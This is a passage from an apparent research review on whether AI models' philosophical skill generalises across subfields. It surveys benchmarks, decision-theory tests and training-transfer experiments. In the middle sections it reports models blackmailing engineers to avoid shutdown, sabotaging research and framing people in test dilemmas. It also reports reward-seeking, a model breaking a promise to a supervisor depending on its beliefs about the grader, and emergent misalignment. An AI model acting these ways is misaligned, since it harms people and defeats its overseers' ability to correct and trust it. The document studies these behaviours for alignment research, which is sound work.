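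*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) contains the most thorough test of analysis. They collected 951 criticisms of short texts on ethics, decision theory, the philosophy of mind, AI safety, politics and other topics. Human experts scored each criticism from 0 to 1 on several scales, including whether its claims are correct, how central its target is, and how strong it is overall. Models then rated the same criticisms. Cooper and colleagues think that rating criticisms reduces the problem of having no agreed answers to score against, because people who disagree about utilitarianism can often agree that a particular objection to it is bad.

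One of the texts is a supposed proof that facts alone can establish what someone ought to do. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One criticism is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts gave this criticism overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, because the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. A better criticism, which the experts scored between 0.95 and 1, is that the second premise includes the claim that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do.

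Three of the experts re-rated some of the criticisms that Emery Cooper, the main rater, had scored. The table compares their average error, meaning their distance from Cooper's scores, with that of GPT-5, the best model. An error of 0 means perfect agreement, and the overall score usually gets half the weight.

| Second expert | Criticisms in common | Expert's average error | GPT-5's average error |
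|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Alexander Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
| Linh Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |

GPT-5 therefore was behind all three experts, though not by a huge margin. The experts had the advantage of working together on the project, while GPT-5 got a simple prompt without examples. The comparison also dates from September 2025, and much stronger models have come out since.

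Six of the experts rated some or all of a set of 52 criticisms, then spent seven or eight hours discussing their differences. They resolved nearly all of the large ones, and even those with opposite views on a conclusion came to agree on how strong a criticism of it was. Three large disagreements remained, including one about how compelling an imagined example was. Judging arguments is apparently easier to score than judging cases, but it still depends partly on intuition.

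### Does philosophical judgment follow general capability?

Cooper and colleagues had worried that training models to please users or to be safe might make them worse at questioning accepted ideas. They found no sign of this in the ranking, where newer and larger models usually did better. Reasoning at length before answering did not improve models' performance overall. It helped Claude Opus 4.1 slightly and made Claude Sonnet 4 slightly worse. They guess that companies train this kind of reasoning mostly on mathematics and coding, and that it does not generalise well to philosophical arguments.

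Ho and colleagues list capability estimates for nine of the models in this ranking. Across the nine, general capability and skill at ranking criticisms correlate at a little under 0.8, about as strongly as two ordinary benchmarks do. But most of this correlation comes from the strongest and weakest models. Without GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, it is only about 0.2. For instance, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked criticisms better than OpenAI's o1, although its general capability was clearly lower. The two studies did not use identical settings, and with only six models the 0.2 could easily be due to chance. So a big gain in general capability seems to bring better judgment of arguments, but among models of similar capability, it is unclear whether the more capable ones are also better philosophers.

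The ranking combines all the topics, so it cannot show whether a model that judges arguments well in ethics also does so in the philosophy of mind. Comparing each model's results across topics would bear most directly on the choice between the general-capacity view and the bundle view.

### Decision theory: competence and attitude

In 2024, Oesterheld and other researchers published a dataset of questions about Newcomb's problem and similar puzzles. They separated competence questions, which have an answer that all decision theorists accept, from attitude questions, on which decision theorists disagree.

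Newcomb's problem can supply both kinds of question. Suppose the fortune is $1,000,000, the small sum is $1,000, and the predictor is right 99% of the time. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news. Someone who takes only the closed box can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, while someone who takes both can expect 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000, so the theory recommends taking only the closed box. Causal decision theory counts only what an action brings about. Since the choice cannot change what is already in the closed box, it recommends taking both. A model that mixes up the two recommendations has made a mistake, whichever theory is right, but which boxes the player ought to take is a question of attitude.

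Models that did better on the competence questions tended to favour evidential decision theory more. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic found the same trend in its 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7. Better reasoners may favour the evidential theory because they see that it is right, but human specialists lean the other way, since decision theorists are more likely than other philosophers to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. At least one of these groups must be a poor guide to the truth, and the more capable models may just have been trained on different texts.

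Competence and attitude are also hard to separate in practice. In comments on the Opus 4.7 result, Emery Cooper noted that some of the attitude questions asked whether the model agreed with a particular argument for a theory. A model can accept a theory and still reject a bad argument for it, so these questions made Opus 4.7 look less favourable to the evidential theory than it was. In a version of the cancer-gene puzzle, the model chose the equivalent of not smoking, although Cooper thinks the evidential theory, properly applied, recommends smoking there. The answer could reflect a different attitude or a mistake in applying the theory.

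Kundu and colleagues tested what models do rather than what they say about theories. Nine models played the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both do better if both cooperate. The researchers told each model how similar the other player was to it, from 0% to 100%. Six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, as the evidential theory suggests. GPT 5.4 mini always defected, as the causal theory recommends. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity but stopped cooperating as similarity rose further, which is hard to reconcile with either theory. Researchers can thus sometimes detect a likely error without knowing which theory is correct, although this study had only ten answers from each model at each similarity level.

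### New arguments and the contrast with mathematics

In 2026, AI models proved major open results in mathematics. Cooper and colleagues do not count such questions as "conceptual", because mathematicians agree on how to settle them. Nobody seems to have documented a comparable achievement in philosophy, such as a model producing a new argument that changed specialists' minds the way Gettier's paper did.

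The nearest case is an article in *Philosophy & Public Affairs*. Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, says in *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article* that Claude wrote most of it and that the journal knew this when it published the article. But Goldstein supplied the thesis, developed some of the arguments and corrected errors. He compares his role to that of a "heavy-handed supervisor" of a doctoral student. The article is evidence that a model can do much of the work on a philosophical paper under close guidance, but it is little evidence of whether a model can find a thesis worth defending. *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content*, in Daily Nous, reports that the journal has since decided to prohibit AI-authored work, so the journal will not provide further evidence of this kind.

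Most other evidence about new work is impressionistic. Bentham's Bulldog ranks current models above most undergraduates and below doctoral students in *Can AI do philosophy?*. *From Text to Discovery* (2026) reports that in earlier experiments, experts could tell philosophical texts by GPT-3 from those by human philosophers more often than chance, but less reliably than researchers had expected. However, a text can sound like a philosopher's without containing a good argument.

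One explanation for the contrast with mathematics is that models are worse at philosophy. The mistake about Aunt Dahlia, GPT-5's distance from the human experts and the failure of extra reasoning to help all support this explanation. But the evidence is from 2025, and it concerns judging other people's arguments.

Another possible explanation is that models are about as good at philosophy as at mathematics, but nobody can find their best philosophical work. Suppose a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts in both subjects. A computer can check formal versions of all 1,000 proofs and pick out the correct one, but someone has to read the philosophical arguments. Even a reader who correctly judged 95% of good arguments and 95% of bad ones would approve about 50 of the 999 bad ones, so fewer than 2% of the arguments she approved would be good.

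Readers also have little time for philosophy by unknown authors. In *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (Daily Nous, 2026), Eric Schwitzgebel argues that an expert human's decision to write a text is evidence that the view deserves attention, and stronger evidence than a model's generating it would be. Relying on this evidence is sensible for a busy reader, but a good argument from a model could then go unnoticed. Mathematics differs because a mathematician who has a checked proof doesn't need to know who wrote it.

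The parts of philosophy that have verifiable answers could help separate the two explanations. A proof can settle whether a set of requirements for a fair voting system is contradictory, but not whether the requirements capture fairness. If models matched specialists on the first kind of question but their arguments on the second kind were rated lower in blind comparisons, that would suggest a real weakness. If they matched specialists on both, the lack of famous results would have more to do with how philosophers find and recognise good work.

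Researchers would also need to have the same models write arguments in several subfields, and ask specialists to rate these alongside human arguments without knowing which are which. The models should be of similar age and size, so that general progress alone does not produce the correlations. An easier first step would be to rank the models in Cooper and colleagues' study separately on decision theory, ethics and the philosophy of mind, since the dataset already has topic labels. But the existing ranking uses only 255 texts across all topics, and many of these have few good criticisms to compare with the bad ones. A model's rank in any one subfield would therefore be very uncertain.

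## Whether training AI on one kind of problem improves others

Training experiments can directly test whether practice in one subject helps with another, which correlated benchmark scores can't show. Researchers make two copies of a model, train one on mathematics, and test both on medicine or programming. The copies are identical until the training starts, so selection effects like those in studies of philosophy students cannot arise. But if the trained copy does better in medicine, that may be only because it learned to write longer answers or to put them in the form the tests require.

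Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a very large collection of documents, a stage called pretraining. They then usually use one or both of two other methods.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on questions paired with complete written answers, which makes it more likely to produce those answers word for word. People or a stronger model may write the answers. The method doesn't require an automatic way to check them, so developers can use it in ethics as easily as in mathematics. However, the model learns to imitate everything in the examples, including their style and mistakes.

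In reinforcement learning on checkable problems, the model writes its own answers and a program scores them, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In a common version, the model answers the same question several times, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. If two of eight answers are correct, the average is 0.25, so the correct answers are 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below. The score depends only on the final answer, so the model can use any method to reach it. Most philosophical questions can't be used in this kind of training because a program can't check their answers.

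### Training on mathematics alone

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 openly available models trained to reason. Most that did well in mathematics had not made similar gains in other areas. Gains transferred more consistently in the models trained by reinforcement learning than in the fine-tuned ones, but the models also differed in size and training data.

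Huan and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment in which they trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a model with 14 billion parameters, on the same mathematics problems. They fine-tuned one copy on a stronger model's worked solutions and trained another by reinforcement learning, using only the correct final answers. The table gives the copies' scores in per cent.

| Test | Before training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
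|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Difficult science questions | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Medical questions | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Questions within a conversation | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| Common sense | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| Following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Recognising made-up information | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

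Both copies improved greatly at mathematics. The reinforcement learning copy also improved on all eight other tests, while the fine-tuned copy got worse on six of them. Whether training on mathematics helps elsewhere therefore depends on the training method, and if skills don't transfer under one method, that doesn't prove they are separate.

The size of the transfer is less certain. On the four reasoning tests outside mathematics (science, programming, planning and medicine), the reinforcement learning copy gained 20.8 points on average. Without the planning test, it gained 9.5 points on average and the fine-tuned copy gained 0.9. The original model scored 10.7 on the planning test, which may mean that it could not plan or that it did not answer in the required form, since a model fresh from pretraining has had little practice at answering questions. On medical questions, which depend heavily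 on factual knowledge, the reinforcement learning copy gained only 2.6 points.

Huan and colleagues found that the words whose use changed most in the reinforcement learning copy were often logical connectives such as "But" and "So", whereas fine-tuning changed the use of many words unrelated to the task. This suggests that the reinforcement learning copy had learned something general. Writing "But" and reconsidering a step could be as useful in an argument about population ethics as in a proof. Still, reasoning at length gave models no overall advantage when Cooper and colleagues had them rate criticisms of philosophical arguments.

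A broader experiment, *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5 models of 7 and 32 billion parameters on six kinds of problem. Training on other subjects readily improved the models' performance in mathematics, programming and science, but performance in the other three domains was harder to improve this way. Mathematics, programming and science are common in pretraining data, so training on other subjects may mainly help a model use what it has already learned.

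If the same holds for philosophy, practice in ethics might help most with well-known debates in epistemology and least with a new problem that few people have written about. In the same experiment, selecting training problems by difficulty improved performance in the subject itself but reduced transfer to others. A developer who selected ethics problems by difficulty to maximize ethics scores might therefore get less improvement elsewhere.

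### Giving advice and facing temptation

Neither experiment tested ethical judgment, but Anthropic has studied whether ethical training carries over from one kind of situation to another. In 2025 it reported that AI models sometimes misbehaved in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for training that would prevent this.

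Three tests measured misbehaviour by giving a model a goal and an unethical way to achieve it: blackmail, sabotaging research, or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option 22% of the time on average. It had finished pretraining before Anthropic published the original dilemmas, so its pretraining data could not have included them.

Kutasov and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI resisted temptations much like those in the tests. Misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. They then produced new transcripts by giving the AI extra instructions, which they removed before training. In these transcripts the AI more often discussed its ethics and values instead of just ignoring the temptation. Training on the best version reduced misbehaviour to about 3%, and roughly three times as much data reduced it to about 1%.

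The next approach used transcripts that were further from the tests, in which the AI faced the dilemma itself and could act by using software tools. In the new transcripts, a user faced the dilemma of whether to reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight. The AI only gave advice, which was thoughtful and in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

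Training on this advice reduced misbehaviour to almost zero, as the larger set of test-like transcripts had done, but it used about 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) instead of 85 million. The two methods differed more on a separate automated audit, which looked for misbehaviour in other situations. Training on test-like situations had not reduced misbehaviour there. Of the models compared, the one trained on advice did best on the audit's overall measure.

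Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's released models, shows the same weakness. It trained on artificial temptations and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models, which had not trained on those temptations.

The quality of the advice mattered more than its topic. To make each transcript, Claude drafted a dilemma and revised it, then drafted the AI's answer and rewrote it using the relevant part of the constitution. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the final rewriting, misbehaviour was 19%, hardly better than the original 22%. When they left out the revision of the dilemma instead, misbehaviour was 2%, which may not really differ from the result of the full procedure. So a collection of ethical dilemmas is not enough to improve a model's behaviour.

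### Reasoning skill or character?

Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the advice worked because it taught ethical reasoning as well as correct answers. That would be a much better result than that of a philosophy course whose students only adopt the accepted verdicts.

However, the training may have changed the model's character more than its skill. A person can know that blackmail is wrong and do it anyway, and the tests measure what the model does, not how well it judges difficult cases. Two of the study's other results suggest that character matters:

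- Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research less often when the AI in the story was called Claude than when it had another name. A name should make little difference if the model simply lacks the skill to see that sabotage is wrong.
- Training a model on documents about the constitution, and on stories about AIs behaving well, reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. Such documents describe how an AI should behave, but they are not practice at giving advice on dilemmas.

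Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude 4 misbehaved because its safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations, whereas the tests required it to act. They think it relied instead on expectations from pretraining, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. Adding descriptions of software tools to the training conversations reduced misbehaviour, even though the tools were useless for the user's request. Whether the safety training carried over to the tests apparently depended partly on a superficial feature, the presence of tools.

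The advice experiment therefore showed that training on conversations about users' dilemmas can improve how a model acts in its own, but it tested only ethics. The training dilemmas also resembled the tests, because in both someone could achieve a goal by doing something they shouldn't. The experiment is good evidence that training on explanations can generalize further than training on examples of the right action, but it doesn't show whether a model would also become better at population ethics, let alone at epistemology.

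### Why results on values conflict

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is more pessimistic about the same company's models. The team studies what happens inside them. Lindsey writes that alignment training, which aims to make models behave as developers intend, "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

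This is consistent with *Teaching Claude Why*, which describes methods chosen because they generalised unusually well and also reports a failure. Lindsey's judgment is still useful to developers, who should expect a new set of training examples to improve performance on similar examples, and perhaps nothing more, until they have tested it.

OpenAI had less success than Anthropic with training on documents about AI behaviour. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports on adding such documents between pretraining and later training. Documents about badly behaved AIs made the model behave worse in situations close to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason. On more realistic tests, it made little difference whether the documents described good or bad AIs. In Anthropic's experiments, the benefits lasted through later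 reinforcement learning. The two companies used different documents, models and tests, so it is unclear which of these explains the difference in results.

Reinforcement learning can improve behaviour beyond the situations used in training. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, trained a model on realistic situations that called for traits such as truthfulness and humility about its knowledge. The model did better on 44 of 53 tests than one trained with the same amount of computing power but without this data. Another model, trained on these traits only in conversations about health, also improved on tests of deception outside health.

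This experiment comes closest to the question about subfields, because the researchers trained the model in one area and tested it in others. But honesty is much the same in medicine and in programming, since in both the model should say what it believes and admit what it doesn't know. A philosopher can be honest in every subfield and still miss the flaw in using average happiness to measure how good a world is. Good dispositions may therefore transfer more easily than the skill of judging arguments.

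Research by AI agents provides similar evidence. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents develop training methods for ten problems, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. But the agents worked on one problem at a time and aimed at several benchmarks for it at once, so the improvement may mostly be near transfer.

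Bad behaviour can spread as well. Jagadeesh and colleagues note that models trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure computer code, sometimes start behaving badly in unrelated situations. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Narrow training can have broad effects that the developer did not intend.

### Learning to please the grader

The usual argument for varied training is that it favours strategies that work on many kinds of problem. Suppose a developer splits 1,000 rounds of training evenly among ten kinds of problem. A trick that works on only one kind can be reinforced in at most 100 rounds, while a strategy that works on all of them can be reinforced in all 1,000. With 100 kinds, the trick's maximum falls to ten rounds and the general strategy's stays at 1,000. Varied training could therefore reinforce looking for counterexamples, but it could also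 reinforce working out which answers the grader favours.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a mathematical framework for why traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, with the same computing power, more varied training will favour strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar result with a deliberately simple model, in which reasoning about reward can start out very rare and still take over if the training is varied enough. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives the same basic explanation, that training reinforces widely useful ways of thinking in more circumstances than narrow ones.

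A trait can also spread without earning any reward itself. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology. If a trait itself doesn't change when an answer is reproduced, the equation is:

change in average trait = covariance of trait and weight / average weight

The weight is how much training multiplies an answer's frequency, and the covariance measures how far the trait and the weight rise together.

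As an invented example, suppose half of a model's answers have a confident tone, and 60% of the confident answers and 40% of the rest are correct. Training gives each correct answer a weight of 2 and every other answer a weight of 1, so the average weight is 1.6 for confident answers and 1.4 for the rest. The confident share rises from 50% to 1.6/(1.6 + 1.4), or 53.3%, although training rewarded only correctness. The equation gives the same rise of 3.3 percentage points, because the covariance between confidence and weight is 0.05 and the average weight of all answers is 1.5.

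*Trait Hitchhiking* showed in a simulation that rewarding only the quality of an action also made traits that went with quality more common and traits that went with poor quality rarer. Training could not increase a trait that no action had at the start. A philosophy grader could likewise encourage a confident tone or a particular theory in every subfield because the better answers in the training set happened to have it.

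Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, measured how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader. They trained copies of the model on invented articles and textbooks, because the model might not have believed them if they had just told it what the grader liked.

One copy learned from these texts that the grader preferred compact Python code called list comprehensions, while users preferred step-by-step loops. Another copy learned the reverse. If the first copy used comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 20% (invented figures), the "grader gap" would be 70 − 20 = 50 percentage points. Giving the grader and users opposite preferences matters because a model trained only on the grader's preference might assume that users shared it.

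Højmark and colleagues applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during training. When the conflict was between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the gap stayed small.

The effect also appeared outside programming style, in a test where the model promised a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. The model's beliefs about the grader influenced whether it kept the promise much more in a late version than in an early one. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues compared gpt-oss-120b with a version that other researchers had trained to cheat for reward. The average grader gap was 33 points for the original and 86 for the cheating version.

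But vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate the result with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable problems, and did not find the effect. This was a project for a training course, and one negative result with a different model does not overturn the original. It does suggest that how much a model learns to defer to the grader depends on details of its training that nobody has yet identified.

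When a program checks proofs correctly, a proof passes if and only if it is right. Philosophy has no such program, so a person or a model has to grade the answers, and the grader's biases about views and style can affect the scores. Suppose a model is trained on ethics questions using a grader that favours long answers with many distinctions. Its answers in epistemology may then get higher scores from the same grader even if its arguments are no better, which would look like transfer between subfields.

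### Testing transfer between subfields

None of these experiments trained a model on one philosophical subfield and tested it on another. Researchers could do this with the task Cooper and colleagues used, in which a model predicts the scores experts gave to criticisms of arguments. The task allows reinforcement learning because a program can reward predictions that are close to the experts' scores.

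Luck would be a good topic, since it matters both in ethics, as with the two drunk drivers, and in epistemology, as with the stopped clock. Researchers could train a copy of a model only on arguments about moral luck and then test it on four sets of new arguments. The three models of case judgment, extended to judging arguments, make different predictions:

| Test arguments | Method model | Subfield model | Restricted model |
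|---|---|---|---|
| Moral luck | Better | Better | Better |
| Other topics in ethics | Better | Better | No change |
| Luck and knowledge | Better | No change | Better only if one skill covers both kinds of luck |
| Other topics in epistemology | Better | No change | No change |

Another copy should train on luck and knowledge and be tested on the same four sets. Otherwise, gains on a set that is easy to improve on could be mistaken for transfer. Researchers should also repeat each kind of training on several copies, with the examples in a different order for each, because a single run may turn out unusually well or badly.

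The experiment would need at least two controls, each trained on as many examples as the moral luck copy, with texts of similar length. The first would train on the same arguments about moral luck, but with the experts' scores shuffled at random among the criticisms, so it could learn the format and the usual range of scores but not what makes a criticism good. The second would train on correctly scored criticisms of arguments about subjects such as football or history, to show how much improvement comes from practice with arguments in general.

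Suppose the original model's average error in epistemology is 0.21, and the error falls to 0.20 after training on shuffled scores, 0.18 after training on football and history, and 0.17 after training on moral luck. The copy trained on moral luck has improved by 0.04. About 0.01 of this comes from learning the format and another 0.02 from practice with arguments, which leaves 0.01 for anything distinctively philosophical. If training on epistemology itself reduces the error to 0.13, that is an improvement of 0.08, eight times the 0.01 that may be distinctively philosophical.

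Researchers would need many examples to detect such a small effect. If the difference between two copies' errors on the same criticism has a standard deviation of 0.15, the uncertainty (standard error) in the average difference over *n* criticisms is 0.15/√*n*. For 0.01 to be three times that uncertainty, *n* must be (3 × 0.15/0.01)² = 2,025. Cooper and colleagues' dataset has fewer than half that many across all topics. Because criticisms of the same text are not fully independent, the true requirement would be higher.

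To find out whether the model has merely learned its graders' tastes, researchers should use different experts for training and testing, preferably with different philosophical views. They could also adapt the method of Højmark and colleagues by teaching two copies of the trained model opposite beliefs about which theory the graders prefer. If the copies then rate the same criticisms differently, some of the model's apparent skill is deference to the graders.

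The answer may differ between philosophical activities, so researchers should also have the same copies judge cases in different orders and write new arguments, which specialists would rate without knowing which copy wrote them. Researchers should try both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, since the two had such different effects in the mathematics experiment.

Researchers should also give the original model a simple instruction, such as to look for unstated assumptions before rating a criticism. If this reduces its errors in epistemology as much as training on moral luck does, the training may only have prompted the model to use a skill it already had. This is quite likely, because the pretraining documents will have included a great deal of epistemology. The model resembles a student who has read widely in every subfield but has practised only ethics. To imitate a student who has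 never read epistemology, researchers would have to remove the subject from the pretraining documents and train a new model from the start, which would cost far more and probably restrict them to a small model.

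## What each answer implies for making AI good at philosophy

A developer who wants an AI model to do philosophy well has to decide how to train it. One strategy is to train it on concrete problems, such as whether average happiness is a good measure in population ethics, and grade its arguments in detail. The other is to aim at general wisdom, for example by rewarding the model, whatever the topic, for considering alternatives, doubting its first answer and noticing what it doesn't know.

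Either view gives a reason to train on concrete problems rather than for general wisdom. If philosophical competence is a general capacity that training can improve, practice on a few concrete problems can build it, and graders can judge an argument about average happiness more easily than they can judge how wise a model is. If competence is a bundle of separate skills, concrete training has to cover every problem that matters, but training for general wisdom doesn't avoid that difficulty, because there is no general capacity to train.

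### Twenty problems and a budget for four

Suppose a developer cares about 20 philosophical problems and can afford to train a model thoroughly on four of them. (All the numbers here are invented.) The model improves by 1 unit on each of the four, and a fraction *t* of that improvement carries over to each of the other 16, for a total gain of 4 + 16*t*. For the same money, broad training would improve the model by 0.4 units on each of the 20, for a total gain of 8. Training on four problems is therefore better if *t* is greater than 0.25.

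But the gain of 0.4 should depend on *t*. If *t* is 0, the problems have nothing in common, so lessons in general wisdom should not help with any of them. A gain of 0.4 would then make sense only if "broad training" meant a little practice on each of the 20 problems, which is a form of concrete training.

A more realistic assumption is that wisdom training improves performance on each problem by *kt*, where *k* is how well wisdom training builds the shared ability compared with concrete practice. The total gain across the 20 problems is then 20*kt*.

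| Fraction carried over (*t*) | Concrete training | Broad training, fixed at 0.4 | Wisdom training, *k* = 0.8 | Wisdom training, *k* = 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 5.6 | 8 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| 0.25 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| 1 | 20 | 8 | 16 | 32 |

If *k* is 1.6, the earlier conclusion reverses, and concrete training is better only when *t* is below 0.25. If *k* is less than 1, concrete training is better however general the ability is. So the developer needs to know *k* as well as *t*. Weak feedback is a reason to expect a low *k*, because graders can't reward wisdom they don't recognise. But Anthropic's training on ethical advice that included explanations generalised further than its training on examples of the right action, which suggests that teaching general reasons can work.

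The choice of problems can matter as much as the choice of strategy. Suppose the subfield model is right, the 20 problems fall evenly into four subfields, and half of any gain carries over within a subfield but none between subfields. If all four training problems come from ethics, only one other problem benefits, and the total gain is 4.5. If the developer trains on one problem from each subfield, all 16 others benefit, and the total gain is 12.

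Adding up gains may also be the wrong measure. If a mistake on any one problem could be disastrous, the developer should care most about the problem where the model improves least. With concrete training, the smallest gain is *t*, so concrete training is better on this measure only if *t* exceeds the fixed broad gain of 0.4.

### Training a model and knowing when to trust it

The developer also needs to know whether to trust the model on problems it hasn't been tested on. Suppose the model has an 80% chance of handling any given problem well. On an extreme general-capacity view, it handles either all problems well or none. On an extreme bundle view, success on one problem is unrelated to success on the others. Suppose also that the developer thinks the two views are equally likely.

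The model then does well on ten problems it did not train on. The chance of this was 80% if the general-capacity view is true and 0.8¹⁰, or 10.7%, if the bundle view is true. The probability of the general-capacity view rises from 50% to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.107), or 88%, and the model has about an 89% chance of doing well on ten more problems. A developer who had been certain of the bundle view would put that chance at only 10.7%.

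Suppose the developer trained the model on the same ten problems until it passed. It would have passed on either view, so its success supports neither. Even if we assume that the general-capacity view implies this training would make the model succeed on every other problem, its chance of success on ten further problems is only about 55%, the average of 100% on that view and 10.7% on the other. Developers should therefore keep some problems out of training, even though the model might have learned something from them.

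Random sampling can justify some trust in a model even if skills do not transfer at all. If a model succeeds on all 59 problems drawn at random from a large collection, the developer can be 95% confident that it would succeed on at least 95% of the collection. A model with a lower success rate would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding on all 59 (0.95⁵⁹ is 4.8%). But the developer would not know which problems the model fails, and the result would not cover problems that first arise in ten years, because nobody can sample those now.

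All of this assumes that the graders recognise good answers, and that the model has not just learned their tastes.

### Dai, Williamson and the comparison with science

The AI safety writer Wei Dai has long worried that AI will advance faster in science than in philosophy. In an interview with the research group Forethought, he discussed whether the wisdom of leading AI models will inevitably lag behind their abilities in coding, mathematics and science. He imagines a well-intentioned AI that must quickly decide which alliances to join, how to bargain and how to treat other AIs. The AI may be unable to rely on its user's judgment, because the user may not be good at philosophy either.

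Dai thinks humans seem to have a general but poorly understood method that lets them make slow progress on many kinds of confusing problem, though he allows that there may be no method that works for every problem. If researchers could describe the human method explicitly, developers might be able to build it into an AI. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), Dai describes how his interests moved from science through probability and decision theory to metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how it works.

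However, humanity's record is weaker evidence for a general method than it seems. Different people made progress on different problems, and many specialists with narrow skills could have produced the same record. Dai's programme also has a circularity problem. According to Williamson's *Reflecting on one's own philosophical practice*, metaphilosophy is part of philosophy, so people or AIs who are bad at philosophy may be bad at metaphilosophy too. One reply to Dai suggests working in stages, using a rough theory of philosophy to develop a better one, as programmers use an early version of a compiler to build the next.

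Dai's main reason for pessimism is that we understand how science works much better than how philosophy works. The argument in the discussion of *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) is that science has Solomonoff induction and mathematics has set theory, but philosophy has nothing similar. Solomonoff induction is an idealised way to make predictions. It considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far and gives shorter programs more weight. A program of 10 bits, for example, starts with 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times the weight of a program of 20 bits. No real computer can fully carry this out, but it gives a precise account of what good prediction would be.

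Timothy Williamson thinks philosophy is one science among many, very old but very immature. In Filosofisk supplement's *An Interview with Timothy Williamson*, he counts any systematic inquiry that aims at knowledge as a science, including mathematics and history. He also points out that philosophers build models much as scientists do. Biologists who want to know why so many species have two sexes can't study lots of species with three, so they work out what would happen in an imaginary one. Philosophers similarly build simplified models of knowledge or language.

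*Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* draws two conclusions about AI from Williamson's view. An AI that can use the methods of science should also be able to use the methods of philosophy, since the two overlap a great deal. And if philosophy advances through small contributions from thousands of people instead of the insights of a few geniuses, many copies of an AI could work on it in parallel. The post nevertheless considers Dai more likely to be right.

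An engineer who rejected quantum mechanics would soon build devices that don't work, but someone with a mistaken theory of population ethics might never encounter a comparable failure. So even if AI can use all the methods of philosophy, developers may find it harder to tell whether it uses them well than they would in science.

Williamson's view does not require a general capacity, though. He notes that philosophy of physics merges into theoretical physics, philosophical logic into mathematics and philosophy of religion into theology. An AI might therefore learn each part of philosophy from the neighbouring discipline, which fits the subfield model. It would then be weakest in subfields where no neighbouring discipline provides good feedback, probably including much of ethics.

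The AI safety advocate Connor Leahy raises a different objection to Dai. In a comment on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, he argues that people easily get lost in long chains of abstract reasoning unless they regularly test their ideas against reality. He expected to learn more philosophy from building a company than from thinking hard by himself. Dai asked which philosophical questions this would clarify. Running a company might teach someone about human motives, but it is hard to see how it would help them choose between average and total happiness.

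### Finding the right way to divide up a subject

A simple general method might still exist. In *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom*, Thane Ruthenis proposes that philosophical reasoning is a single operation, finding a good way to divide a subject into parts that people can study separately. Chemists divide matter into atoms and molecules, and economists describe markets in terms of agents, resources and trades. On this account, philosophers do the same for the world as a whole, and a successful division creates a new science.

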